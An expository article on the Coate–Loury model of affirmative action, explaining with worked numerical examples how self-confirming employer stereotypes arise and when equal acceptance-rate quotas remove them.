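# The Coate–Loury model of affirmative action: why equal acceptance rates need not produce equal effort

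## The question and the theories behind it

The Coate–Loury model is a model of discrimination in which employers' beliefs about a group of workers and those workers' decisions to acquire skills determine each other. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury used it in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) to study affirmative action, which raises a disadvantaged group's share of jobs, promotions or university places by giving its members some preference or setting targets for their number. They asked whether the gains from such a policy can continue after it ends, or whether the policy has to be permanent.

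Until then, economists had mostly asked how much of the rise in black workers' earnings relative to white workers' since the 1960s affirmative action could explain. Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, report that the ratio of black to white men's median earnings in the United States climbed steeply from the late 1960s to the middle or late 1970s, slipped until the mid-1980s, stood at 0.62 in 1987 and reached 0.77 by 2000. They warn against crediting all of this to changes in discrimination, since black workers' schooling improved over the early years and many black men with poor prospects left the labour force, and so dropped out of the figures. The ratio had already fallen once by the time Coate and Loury wrote, so nobody could assume that gains would last.

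In popular debate, advocates said that preferential policies let minority workers show what they can do, and so break down negative views of them. Critics said that the policies force employers to lower their standards, and that the resulting poor performance confirms the prejudice. A temporary programme can bring permanent gains if the advocates are right, but the gains last only as long as the programme if the critics are.

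Coate and Loury found that, under some conditions, a rule that equalises two groups' promotion rates is certain to end employers' negative beliefs about one of them. Under other conditions, which they considered equally plausible, those beliefs survive and may even get worse, although the two groups start out identical in ability. This happens because an employer who still doubts a group will tend to comply by lowering the standard for its members, which can make it less worthwhile for them to become qualified.

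That answer concerns only beliefs. Coate and Loury acknowledge that some employers may refuse to promote members of a group they know to be capable, in which case regulation would have to continue until the employers' attitudes changed or competition weakened them. How long a policy must last therefore depends on what causes the discrimination, and economists had several theories about the cause.

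### Discrimination as a taste

The oldest theory comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Becker treated an employer's dislike of a group as a taste that the employer will pay to indulge. He measured its strength with a discrimination coefficient, d. An employer who pays a member of the disliked group a wage w behaves as though the wage were (1 + d) times w. If d is 0.2, the employer treats a black worker who asks for 10 dollars an hour as costing 12, and so will hire an equally good white worker at 11, paying an extra dollar an hour.

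The theory's weak point is that prejudiced employers lose money by discriminating. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) reports Kenneth Arrow's objection that employers without a taste for discrimination get the same work for less money, so in a competitive market they should grow until they take over, and the wage gap should fade. Later economists rescued the theory by adding friction to the search for work. If some employers turn black applicants away, black workers gain less from continuing to search, so they accept lower offers, and even unprejudiced firms can pay them less.

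### Discrimination as a guess

Another account of discrimination does not assume that decision-makers dislike a group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, use the term statistical discrimination for cases where a decision-maker relies on a visible characteristic as a stand-in for something relevant that they cannot see.

Suppose a choir director wants singers who have practised the audition piece, but she cannot watch them practise and hears each of them only once. A singer who has practised gets through the piece cleanly eight times in ten, and one who has not does so four times in ten. The audition is therefore a noisy signal, meaning that it gives her evidence of practice but not proof.

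By Bayes' rule, what she should conclude from a clean audition depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose she believes that half the singers from the north of the town practise. Out of 100 northerners, she would expect 40 of the 50 who practised to sing cleanly, along with 20 of the 50 who did not. A northerner who sings cleanly therefore has a two in three chance of having practised. Suppose she also believes that only one in five singers from the south practise. Out of 100 southerners, she would expect clean auditions from 16 who practised and 32 who did not, so a southerner who sings cleanly has a one in three chance of having practised. If she admits anyone who is more likely than not to have practised, she accepts the northerner and rejects the southerner after hearing the same performance from both.

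Coate and Loury write the rule compactly. Let π be the share of a group that the decision-maker believes to be qualified, and let φ be the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing this signal from an unqualified person divided by the chance of seeing it from a qualified one. The probability that the person is qualified is then

1 / [1 + φ(1 − π)/π].

For a clean audition, φ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Substituting π = 0.5 and π = 0.2 gives the same two in three and one in three as before.

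Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, applied this sort of reasoning to hiring. He begins with a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better dinner, but the rule is sensible if he thinks the hotel's restaurant is the worse choice at least half the time and finding out would cost too much. An employer who believes that black or female applicants are less qualified on average, and who finds information about individuals expensive, behaves in the same way.

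In Phelps's model an applicant's test score equals true skill plus random error. The employer's best guess at the skill is a weighted average of the person's own score and the average of the person's group:

best guess = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group average,

where γ is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variance of skill and the variance of the error. A noisier test means a smaller γ, and the employer leans harder on the group. Let two groups both average 50, with γ equal to 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. Applicants who score 70 get estimates of 66 and 60, so the noisier test hurts strong candidates. Applicants who score 30 get estimates of 34 and 40, so it helps weak ones.

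Economists, including Coate and Loury, usually cite Phelps for this case, in which the signal is noisier for one group, but it is an afterthought in his note. For most of the note, Phelps assumed that employers expect black applicants to have lower average ability and a wider spread of ability than white applicants. A wider spread raises γ, with the curious result that above some score a black applicant looks better than a white applicant with the same score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found Phelps's assumption unappealing because the Scholastic Aptitude Test was known to predict college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

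Their larger complaint was that a theory of unequal pay for equal ability should not begin by assuming unequal ability. If the two groups have the same average ability, the gains and losses at the two ends of the scale cancel out and both groups earn the same on average. Onuchic gives the general reason, which is that when pay equals expected productivity, the average over all possible signals equals the group's true average, however noisy the signals are. A gap in average pay therefore requires another assumption. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz supplied one in 1983 by letting workers choose how much to invest in their own skill. In their model investment is proportional to γ, because improving raises a worker's pay less when the test is noisy. With the values above, the group with the noisy test invests five-eighths as much as the other and earns less.

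Phelps did not think any of this excused discrimination. "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," he wrote. But his version is poorly suited to the question of permanence, because it takes the difference between the groups as given, whether in average, spread or noise, and assumes that employers' beliefs about it are accurate. A quota could make employers hire more people from the doubted group, but it would give them no reason to change their beliefs about that group.

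### Beliefs that come true

Now suppose the singers know how the director judges them. In each half of the town, 20% of singers practise because they enjoy it, 30% will practise if it gives them a decent chance of a place, and 50% will not practise either way. In the north a clean audition wins a place, so practising raises a singer's chance of getting in from 40% to 80%. The first two groups both practise, so half the northern singers do. In the south even a clean audition does not win a place, so only the 20% who enjoy practising do it. The director believed that 50% practise in the north and 20% in the south, and both beliefs are correct.

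Economists call such a state an equilibrium. Everyone does the best they can given what the others do, and people's beliefs lead to behaviour that confirms them. More than one equilibrium can exist for the same people. If the director had begun with the opposite opinions, the southerners would be the ones who practised.

Kenneth Arrow brought this idea to the labour market in "The Theory of Discrimination", published in 1973 in Ashenfelter and Rees's *Discrimination in labor markets*, a collection of papers from a 1971 conference at Princeton. In Fang and Moro's summary, the argument assumes that employers can see a worker's race at no cost, must pay to learn the worker's skill, and start with a belief about how common skill is in each group. A firm has skilled and unskilled jobs, and it pays the skilled wage only to people who turn out to be skilled. Competition drives its profit on each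 hire to zero, so the fewer skilled people a group contains, the more the firm must lower the wages of those who pass to recover the cost of testing those who fail.

In an invented example, a skilled worker in a skilled job produces 100, a test costs 10, and an unskilled job pays 40. If the firm believes that half of a group is skilled, it expects to run two tests for every skilled worker it finds, and the skilled wage is 100 − 20 = 80. If it believes that only a quarter is skilled, it expects to run four, and the wage is 60. Workers train when the gain in pay covers their cost of training, which is 5 for a quarter of each group, 30 for another quarter and 70 for the rest. At a skilled wage of 80 the gain is 40, so the two quarters with the lowest costs train, and half the group is skilled. At a wage of 60 the gain is 20, so only one quarter trains. Each belief is therefore confirmed, and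 if the firm holds a different one about each of two groups with identical costs, the groups end up with different skills and wages.

Fang and Moro point out a problem with Arrow's version. An unskilled worker who takes a skilled job is paid nothing once the test reveals the truth, and could have had the unskilled wage instead, so it is hard to see why such a worker would apply. More generally, models of this type assume that the groups would be equally skilled if employers treated them alike, and Lang and Lehmann doubt that such models deserve preference over ones that allow for differences in schooling, neighbourhood and family circumstances. They also judged, in 2011, that theories built on self-confirming stereotypes had little empirical content as they then stood. And because the groups begin identical, the theory does not determine which of them employers will doubt, so the explanation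 has to come from history.

### From unequal wages to unequal jobs

Coate and Loury reasoned that affirmative action could change employers' beliefs only if employers revise those beliefs with experience and workers can change that experience by becoming more productive. They built on Arrow's theory, which has both features. The assumption that the groups are identical also matters, because if a quota fails even when the groups differ only in what employers believe about them, the failure can't be blamed on a difference in talent.

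Coate and Loury made one large change to Arrow's model, in which members of the doubted group earn less for the same work. By 1993 such unequal pay was a flagrant breach of American equal-employment law and fairly easy to detect. They therefore gave both groups the same pay in the same job and let employers discriminate over who gets the better job. This kind of discrimination is subtler, and it is the kind affirmative action seeks to counteract. The change also resolves the problem left open in Arrow's model, because in the new model everyone, qualified or not, is better off in the good job, so unqualified people have every reason to try for it. The drawback is that wages stay fixed even when affirmative action is introduced.

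Coate and Loury use "negative stereotype" to mean an employer's belief that fewer members of one group are qualified. In everyday use the term suggests a false belief, but in their model the belief is correct in equilibrium. Aigner and Cain had already argued against theories that rest on employers' mistakes, on the grounds that firms that persistently misjudge people lose money to firms that do not. In Coate and Loury's model, anyone who explains the gap in qualifications by some inherent limitation of the group is mistaken, because the employers' own expectations brought it about.

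In the model, "affirmative action" means only a requirement that employers assign the same share of each group to the better job. Employers may use whatever standards produce that result. The term does not cover outreach, training or changes to interviews. Coate and Loury thought this a fair approximation to most actual programmes, under which the share of women and minorities in each position was meant to match their share of the available candidates within a reasonable period.

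A more obvious remedy would be to require the same decision for people with the same signal, whatever their group. This colour-blind rule would give both groups equal reason to become qualified, and the difference in beliefs would disappear. Coate and Loury set it aside because nobody could enforce it. An inspector can count how many singers from each side of the town got into the choir, but would need to have heard every audition to know whether the director judged both groups by the same standard. Coate and Loury's own example is an outsider trying to work out whether a university applied one standard in two tenure decisions. A regulator who sees only who got the job can demand only equal acceptance rates, a condition that machine learning researchers now call demographic parity.

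## How a group's bad reputation can confirm itself

When a regulator orders equal acceptance rates, the effect depends on how employers and workers would interact without the order. Coate and Loury's model contains only two decisions. Workers decide whether to become qualified, and employers decide who gets the good job. Each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

### The order of play

Coate and Loury imagine a large number of identical employers and a larger population of workers, of whom a share λ are W's and the rest are B's. Events happen in this order:

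1. Chance gives each worker a group and a cost, c, of becoming qualified.
2. Each worker decides whether to pay that cost, which Coate and Loury call investing.
3. Chance matches the workers with employers, many workers to each.
4. The employer sees each worker's group and a signal θ between 0 and 1, which might come from a test, an interview or a period of observation at work.
5. The employer gives each worker either the good job or an ordinary one.
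6. Both sides receive their payoffs.

Investment can mean working hard in high school or acquiring good manners and work habits. Employers never observe it directly. If they did, they would have no reason to consider which group a worker belongs to.

Everyone can do the ordinary job, but only a qualified worker can do the good one. The employer may choose between them at hiring or when deciding whether to promote someone from an entry-level post. A worker gains ω from getting the good job, qualified or not. The employer gains x_q by giving it to a qualified worker and loses x_u by giving it to an unqualified one. Both sides' payoffs from the ordinary job are set to zero. The employer's decisions depend on x_q and x_u only through their ratio, r = x_q/x_u.

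Coate and Loury assume that pay is fixed and equal within each job, and that fair-hiring laws stop employers from turning away the B's they meet. They need the second assumption because an employer who doubts B's expects to earn more from a W, and would otherwise prefer to deal only with W's. They did not think letting wages adjust would change their conclusions about beliefs. Fang and Moro agree when each worker's output simply adds to the total, but not for more complicated kinds of production.

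The two groups have the same distribution of costs, G(c), and the distribution of a worker's signal depends only on whether the worker is qualified, not on whether the worker is a B or a W. Any gap between the groups must therefore come from what employers believe and how workers respond.

The remaining assumption about the signal is that the likelihood ratio φ(θ) falls as the signal rises, so a higher signal is always better evidence that a worker is qualified. Fang and Moro point out that this assumption doesn't restrict the model. If a middling test score were the best evidence, an analyst could relabel the scores in order of how strongly they indicate a qualified worker, and the assumption would hold.

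### The employer's rule

An employer can make two kinds of mistake: giving the good job to someone who can't do it, or keeping it from someone who can. Let ξ be the probability that a worker is qualified once the employer has seen the signal. Giving that worker the good job brings in ξx_q − (1 − ξ)x_u on average, and the ordinary job brings in nothing. The employer should therefore choose the good job whenever ξx_q is at least (1 − ξ)x_u, or equivalently whenever

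r ≥ (1 − ξ)/ξ.

The right-hand side is the odds that the worker is unqualified. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the signal, (1 − π)/π, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the signal. The rule becomes: give the worker the good job if

r ≥ [(1 − π)/π] φ(θ).

Since φ falls as θ rises, any signal better than an acceptable one is also acceptable. The employer's best policy is therefore to set a standard, s\*(π), equal to the lowest signal that satisfies the rule. As π rises, (1 − π)/π falls and the employer can accept a weaker signal, so the standard is lower for a group with a better reputation.

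An example with invented numbers, not Coate and Loury's, shows the size of the effect. Let r be 0.2, so that one bad placement costs the employer as much as five good ones earn. The employer then needs to be at least five-sixths sure that a worker is qualified. Let the signal θ run from 0 to 1, with density f_q = 2θ for qualified workers and f_u = 2(1 − θ) for unqualified ones. The likelihood ratio f_u/f_q is (1 − θ)/θ, so an unqualified worker is three times as likely as a qualified one to produce a signal of 0.25, a third as likely to produce 0.75, and equally likely to produce 0.5.

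Take two workers who both score 0.6. One belongs to a group in which employers believe five-sixths are qualified, and the score raises that to about 88%, which is enough. The other belongs to a group in which they believe five-eighths are qualified. The same score raises the estimate only to about 71%, and this worker gets the ordinary job. Solving the rule for the cut-off gives

s\*(π) = 5(1 − π)/(5 − 4π),

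which is 1/2 for the group with the better reputation and 3/4 for the other.

### The worker's rule

A worker who faces the standard s gets the good job with probability 1 − F_q(s) if qualified and 1 − F_u(s) if not. Investing raises the chance by the difference between them, F_u(s) − F_q(s), and the good job is worth ω, so the expected gain from investing is

β(s) = ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)].

A worker invests if c is no more than β(s), and the share of the group that becomes qualified is G(β(s)).

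If the standard is 0, everyone gets the good job, and if it is 1, nobody does. In both cases qualifications make no difference, so the incentive to invest, β, is zero. When employers raise the standard slightly, the workers who lose out are those whose signals fall between the old and new standards. If φ is above 1 at that point, the change excludes a larger fraction of unqualified workers than of qualified ones, which widens the gap between their chances of getting the good job and makes investing more worthwhile. If φ is below 1, it excludes a larger fraction of qualified workers, and the gap narrows. The incentive therefore rises with the standard up to ŝ, where φ = 1, and falls after that.

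In the illustration, let the good job be worth ω = 5/3 and let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that G(c) = c and β(s) is also the share of workers who invest. The signal densities give F_q(s) = s² and F_u(s) = 2s − s², and so

β(s) = (10/3)s(1 − s).

Investment peaks at a standard of ŝ = 1/2. There a qualified worker has a 3/4 chance of the good job and an unqualified worker has a 1/4 chance, so investing is worth half of the job's value of 5/3, and five-sixths of the group invest. The chances are 7/16 and 1/16 at a standard of 3/4, and 15/16 and 9/16 at a standard of 1/4. In both cases the difference is 3/8, and only five-eighths invest. The higher standard discourages investment because most qualified workers fail to meet it, and the lower one does so because most unqualified workers pass.

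If two groups have the same distribution of investment costs, the group that invests less must gain less from investing. That prediction has drawn criticism. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) cites work by Derek Neal and William Johnson (1996) and by Neal (2006) arguing that black Americans have stronger incentives to acquire skills than white Americans, which does not fit models of this kind.

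### Where the two rules meet

A belief leads employers to a standard, the standard gives workers an incentive, and the incentive determines how many of them become qualified. The belief confirms itself if that number matches it. In symbols, an equilibrium belief about a group satisfies

π = G(β(s\*(π))).

Coate and Loury apply this condition separately to the beliefs about B's and W's. The two groups can be in different equilibria only if the equation has more than one solution. Nothing else in the model links the groups, and λ, the share of W's, does not appear in the equation. *Ban The Box?* (2022) describes group membership in such a model as a device for selecting an equilibrium, since employers and workers use it to determine which of several possible sets of expectations to act on.

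Coate and Loury draw the equation as two curves on a graph, with the standard on the horizontal axis and the share of qualified workers on the vertical axis. The employers' curve, EE, shows what share of a group employers must believe is qualified for them to choose each standard. It slopes downward because employers set higher standards for groups they doubt. The workers' curve, WW, shows the share of workers who invest at each standard. It rises from zero to a peak at ŝ, then falls back to zero. Equilibria are the points where the curves meet.

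| Standard | Belief at which employers choose it (EE) | Share of workers who then invest (WW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 93.75% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 0.6 | 76.9% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 35.7% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Employers' beliefs about how many of a group's members are qualified are correct at three values of s, the lowest test score that earns the good job. At s = 1/2, employers believe that five-sixths of the group are qualified, and at s = 3/4 they believe that five-eighths are. At s = 1, they believe that nobody is qualified and give nobody the good job, so nobody invests. If W's are at s = 1/2 and B's are at s = 1, two-thirds of W's and no B's get the good job, although both groups began with the same investment costs and took the same test.

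Coate and Loury's Proposition 1 gives general conditions under which such a thing can happen. Suppose that φ is continuous, strictly decreasing and always above zero, that G is continuous, and that nobody can become qualified for free, so G(0) = 0. If there is some standard s between 0 and 1 for which

G(β(s)) > φ(s)/[r + φ(s)],

then the equilibrium equation has at least two solutions above zero, besides the solution at zero. The right-hand side is the height of EE at s, so the condition means that at some standard more workers would invest than employers need to see in order to set it. The proof follows from the shapes of the curves. EE lies above WW near both ends, where WW drops to zero, and if it lies below WW somewhere in the middle, the curves must cross at least twice. The condition is sure to hold if either r or ω is large enough.

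The illustration does not quite fit the proposition, because φ falls to zero at a signal of 1, meaning that a worker with a perfect score is certainly qualified. One therefore has to solve for the crossings of EE and WW directly, and they depend on the size of the reward. If the good job were worth 1.5 instead of 5/3, EE would lie above WW everywhere between the ends, and the only equilibrium for either group would be at zero. The groups would then be equal, with nobody from either in the good job.

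In the worst outcome of Coate and Loury's model, a group that expects no reward contains no qualified workers at all. This follows from the condition G(0) = 0, which means that every worker bears some cost to become qualified. In the choir example, by contrast, a fifth of the southern singers practised because they enjoyed it, so the director's estimate of the share who practised never fell below 20%. Cost distributions with a different shape allow a less extreme gap, in which some B's are qualified and some get the good job, but fewer than among W's. Coate and Loury's diagram shows such a case.

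Fang and Moro describe how to construct as many such cases as one likes. They start with any standard, then find the share of workers employers must believe have invested in order to set it, and the gain from investing that it gives workers. The standard and belief form an equilibrium under any cost distribution in which exactly that share of workers has costs no higher than the gain, and there are infinitely many such distributions. Self-confirming stereotypes therefore don't need peculiar assumptions. But the theory also rules out few patterns unless someone can measure the costs, which partly explains Lang and Lehmann's complaint that theories of this type had little empirical content.

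This result depends on noise in the signal. If the test carried no information, F_u and F_q would be the same, β would be zero at every standard, and nobody would ever invest. At the other extreme, *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) considers a rule that identifies every qualified and unqualified person correctly. Workers then get the good job if and only if they invest, so their group's reputation no longer matters. Only one equilibrium above zero remains, in which every group has the same qualified share, G(ω). With the illustration's numbers, ω is higher than anyone's cost, so every worker would invest, compared with at most five-sixths under the noisy test.

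### Which equilibria last

An equilibrium is a poor explanation of lasting inequality if the slightest mistake about a group would upset it. Coate and Loury test for this by supposing that employers revise their beliefs step by step. In each round employers set the standard that suits their current belief, workers respond, and the share who invest becomes the belief for the next round:

π(next) = G(β(s\*(π(now)))).

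An equilibrium is locally stable if this process returns to it after a small error. On the graph, this means EE must be steeper than WW where they cross, ignoring the sign of the slopes.

In the illustration, suppose employers start out believing that 70% of a group are qualified. They set a standard of about 0.68, and 72% invest. The belief then rises to 75%, 78% and 81%, and settles at five-sixths. If they start at 50%, the standard is about 0.83, and only 46% invest. The share then falls to 42%, 37% and 31%, and continues towards zero. The dividing line between these two paths is five-eighths. A belief of exactly five-eighths would confirm itself, but any small deviation from it grows by about a third in each round, so no group is likely to stay there. Near zero, a small deviation shrinks by about a third in each round. The two lasting positions are therefore five-sixths and zero, and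 a group's starting reputation determines which one it reaches.

A reputation can also be too good. If employers believed that 95% of a group were qualified, they would accept anyone with a signal above about 0.21. Getting the good job would then be so easy that only 55% of the group would invest, which is below the dividing line, and the belief would keep falling to zero. In the illustration, any belief above 93.75% falls to zero in this way, because it leads employers to set a standard below 1/4.

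Under the conditions of Proposition 1, the equilibrium in which nobody invests is locally stable. If φ never reaches zero, even a perfect score leaves some doubt. When employers think a group has very few qualified workers, that doubt is enough to keep them from giving anyone in the group the good job, even if a few members are qualified. In the illustration, a perfect score removes all doubt, and this equilibrium is stable only because the rewards are modest. If ω were above 2.5, a small number of qualified workers would be enough to make employers' belief about the group start to rise. Proposition 1 does not guarantee a second stable equilibrium above zero, which Coate and Loury note requires a little more structure.

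Coate and Loury also show that everyone prefers an equilibrium with a higher π. Workers face a lower standard, so each is more likely to get the good job even without changing the decision to invest, and employers draw on a group with more qualified people. In the illustration, every W can expect a gain of at least 5/12, net of the cost of investing, while B's gain nothing. An employer earns an average of one-twelfth of x_u on each W and nothing on a B. Employers therefore lose from the stereotype, as B's do.

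A further source of waste affects both groups. When a worker invests, employers raise their estimate of everyone else in the same group and lower the standard they apply to all of them. The worker gets no reward for this benefit to others, so has no reason to take it into account. Fang and Moro call this an informational externality and trace the multiple equilibria to it.

W's do not compete with B's for a fixed number of good jobs, so they would lose nothing if B's moved to the better equilibrium. Fang and Moro compare the two groups to people living on separate islands. The model therefore cannot explain why one group might resist another's progress. Onuchic notes that the dominant group can benefit from discrimination when the groups' wages depend on each other, as in Andrea Moro and Peter Norman's 2004 model.

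Because each group's equilibrium is determined separately, nothing in the Coate–Loury model pushes the groups apart once both are at the same stable equilibrium. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2020) contrasts this with a model in which buyers choose sellers by their ratings. If buyers begin to favour well-rated sellers from one group, those sellers trade and receive reviews more often, so their good ratings become more reliable, which gives buyers a reason to keep favouring them. Equal treatment can therefore be unstable, and discrimination can arise even when only one equilibrium treats the groups equally. Che and colleagues argue that this makes discrimination a more robust prediction in their model than in Coate and Loury's. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) nonetheless reports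 laboratory experiments that induced statistical discrimination in interactions between firms and workers.

### Why one employer cannot break the pattern

Employers lose money on the stereotype, but Coate and Loury argue that an employer who abandoned it alone would change nothing, even if all employers understood how the pattern worked. Workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to the standards they expect across the whole market.

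Suppose the illustration has 100 employers who all refuse every B, and one of them then lowers its standard for B's to 1/2. A B has one chance in 100 of meeting that employer, so the expected gain from investing is a hundredth of 5/6, and fewer than 1% of B's invest. About a quarter of the B's the employer meets will score above 1/2, and nearly all of those will be unqualified. It gives them the good job and so loses, on average, about a quarter of x_u for every B it meets. The other 99 employers have no reason to change their standards.

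The outcome would be different if more than 75 of the 100 employers lowered their standard to 1/2 at once. More than five-eighths of B's would then find it worthwhile to invest. That share is above the dividing line, so employers' belief about it would rise to five-sixths on its own.

A single employer who hired the whole group could raise investment without anyone's cooperation. By announcing a standard of 1/2 and keeping to it, this employer would lead five-sixths of B's to invest and would earn one-twelfth of x_u on each of them instead of nothing. No other standard would earn more. This employer can influence the workers' decisions, whereas each of Coate and Loury's many employers takes them as given. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) distinguishes models of statistical discrimination, where rules and behaviour only have to be consistent with each other, from models in which a designer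 commits to a rule first and takes people's responses into account.

Even a lone employer, however, could keep a negative view of B's by mistaking the cause of their low qualification rate. An employer who believed that B's had less innate ability would see few of them qualify and take this as proof. Coate and Loury note that an employer who understood the situation would experiment with different standards to find the cause.

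Coate and Loury were less sure about the effect of competition among employers. In their model all employers hold the same beliefs, which is reasonable once an equilibrium exists, since they all draw workers from a common pool. They considered what would happen if employers began with different beliefs and workers had some say in whom they worked for. B's who had invested might seek out an employer known for giving them a fair chance, and that employer would meet a better-qualified group than its rivals did. Coate and Loury left the question open, but argued that government action might still help speed up the change, especially where competition is weak.

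When workers and employers are matched at random, breaking the stereotype requires either employers acting together or government intervention. Coate and Loury thought affirmative action might work, because it forces all employers at once to give the good job to more of the workers they doubt.

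## When equal acceptance rates remove the stereotype

The colour-blind rule, which Coate and Loury set aside as unenforceable, would hold B's and W's to a single standard and so give them the same incentive. Even if a regulator could enforce the rule, it would not guarantee a good result for either group.

In the invented example, employers initially believe that five-sixths of W's and no B's are qualified. Suppose W's are 90% of workers. An employer that must ignore group membership then faces a pool in which 75% are qualified, so it sets a single standard of 0.625, and 78% of each group invest. The common belief then rises to five-sixths. This happens only if more than five-eighths of the pool is qualified at the start, which requires W's to be more than three-quarters of all workers. If their share is below three-quarters, the common belief falls to zero, and W's lose their good jobs too.

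### Why the regulator counts outcomes

A regulator could enforce the colour-blind rule only if she saw everything the employer relied on. Suppose she knows workers' exam grades but not how they did at interview. She can insist that B's and W's with the same grade get the good job equally often, but an employer who doubts B's can still judge their interviews by a different standard. In effect, she is imposing a quota within each grade. Coate and Loury therefore expect a colour-blind rule to work much like a quota whenever the regulator has coarser information than the employer.

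In *Equality and Efficiency*, Lundberg (1989) also studied equal-opportunity rules when regulators know little about individual firms' personnel policies. In a later paper, which Fang and Moro summarise, she described how companies can evade rules about the hiring process by relying on variables correlated with race. Monitoring outcomes instead may then reduce inequality more, but it puts more workers in the wrong jobs. The objection to the colour-blind rule is much weaker where decisions are based on a recorded score, because an auditor can inspect the score.

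### The quota as a constraint

The quota leaves the workers' side of the model alone. They still compare their cost with β(s), so the WW curve stays where it was. The employer can no longer choose the two standards separately, however. If it believes that a share π of a group is qualified and sets the standard s, it expects to give the good job to a share

p(s, π) = π[1 − F_q(s)] + (1 − π)[1 − F_u(s)]

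of that group. Its expected profit on each member is

P(s, π) = π[1 − F_q(s)]x_q − (1 − π)[1 − F_u(s)]x_u.

Under the quota, it chooses the standards s_b and s_w to maximise

(1 − λ)P(s_b, π_b) + λP(s_w, π_w), subject to p(s_b, π_b) = p(s_w, π_w).

The share of W's, λ, made no difference before, but now it determines which way of complying reduces the employer's payoff less. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) distinguishes "underacceptance", which turns away qualified people from the advantaged group, from "overacceptance", which takes in unqualified people from the disadvantaged one. When B's are a small minority, lowering their standard affects few placements, while raising the standard for W's would lose the employer many good ones.

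Coate and Loury simplify enforcement by leaving out the option of breaking the rule and risking a penalty, which a fuller model would include. Employers only have to set standards that they expect will meet the quota on average, so an employer with mistaken beliefs can miss the quota despite trying to comply.

In an equilibrium under the quota, the employer's standards must be its best choice given its beliefs and the quota, and its beliefs must match the share of each group that invests at those standards. Any equilibrium without the quota in which the employer held the same beliefs about both groups still qualifies, because the employer would choose equal standards for them anyway. The quota therefore always permits an equal outcome, but it may also permit unequal ones.

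### Equal rates, unequal incentives

Rearranging the formula for p shows why it might:

p(s, π) = [1 − F_u(s)] + π[F_u(s) − F_q(s)] = [1 − F_u(s)] + πβ(s)/ω.

A group's acceptance rate is the chance that an unqualified worker gets the good job, plus the share of qualified workers multiplied by the extra chance that being qualified brings. The quota equalises this rate across groups, but a worker deciding whether to invest cares only about the extra chance.

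In the example, employers give the good job to two-thirds of W's, and a W gains 5/6 by investing. If the quota takes effect while employers still believe that no B is qualified, they have to lower the standard for B's to about 0.18 to give two-thirds of them the good job. A qualified B then has a 97% chance of getting it and an unqualified B a 67% chance, so a B gains only about 1/2 by investing. That is about three-fifths of a W's gain, even though employers are aiming at the same acceptance rate for both groups. Choosing two-thirds of B's by lot would also satisfy the quota, but it would give them no reason to invest.

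An incentive of 1/2 is still far higher than the zero B's had before. Whether it rises to match the incentive W's have depends on how acceptance rates respond to standards once employers' beliefs match workers' behaviour.

### Proposition 2

In equilibrium the belief about a group is correct, so π equals G(β(s)). The share of the group that gets the good job then depends on the standard alone. Coate and Loury call this function p̂:

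p̂(s) = p(s, G(β(s))).

The quota requires p̂(s_b) = p̂(s_w), where p̂(s) is the acceptance rate of a group held to standard s. A standard of 0 gives everyone the good job and a standard of 1 gives it to nobody, so p̂(0) = 1 and p̂(1) = 0. If p̂ is strictly decreasing between 0 and 1, no two standards produce the same acceptance rate. Employers must then hold both groups to the same standard, so the groups have the same incentive to invest and invest at the same rate, and employers hold the same beliefs about them.

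Proposition 2 states that if p̂ is decreasing on the interval from 0 to 1, employers hold the same belief about both groups in every equilibrium under the quota. The proof does not use λ or the employer's payoff ratio r, so the result holds however small group B is and however costly a bad placement is. A temporary quota is also enough, because once the groups have reached such an equilibrium, employers would choose the same standards without it.

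### Two effects of a higher standard

Raising the standard reduces the share of workers who meet it if the share who are qualified stays the same. But below ŝ, the standard at which the incentive to invest is strongest, a higher standard also leads more workers to invest, which makes them more likely to pass.

In the example, ŝ is 1/2. Raising the standard from 0.2 to 0.3 would cut the share who get the good job from 81.1% to 71.4% if nobody changed their investment decision. But the higher standard also raises investment from 53.3% to 70%, and investing makes each additional investor 42 percentage points more likely to pass. This adds 7 points, which offsets most of the drop and leaves the share at 78.4%. Above ŝ, a higher standard lowers the share both by excluding more people and by discouraging investment.

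The general condition comes from the slope of p̂. Substituting G(β(s)) for π in the rearranged formula and differentiating gives

p̂′(s) = −f_u(s) + η(β(s))[f_u(s) − f_q(s)], where η(c) = d[cG(c)]/dc = G(c) + cG′(c).

The function η describes the workers' costs, and it is large when a small rise in the reward would draw in many more investors. At standards below ŝ, f_u is greater than f_q, and the slope is negative if and only if

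φ(s)/[φ(s) − 1] > η(β(s)).

This is Coate and Loury's condition (5), and p̂ falls throughout if the condition holds at every standard below ŝ. Fang and Moro find it rather difficult to interpret, and Coate and Loury acknowledge the difficulty themselves, since the test, the costs and the reward all enter at once. They therefore worked out two cases, in both of which μ is the average cost of becoming qualified:

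| Distribution of costs | The quota is sure to work if either |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 2μ | φ(0) is below 2, or β(ŝ) is at most μ |
| Exponential (many low costs, a few very high ones) | φ(0) is below about 8.4, or β(ŝ) is at most μ |

φ(0) compares how likely unqualified and qualified workers are to get the worst possible score. If it is large, a very low score is strong evidence that the worker did not invest. β(ŝ) is the most that investing can ever be worth.

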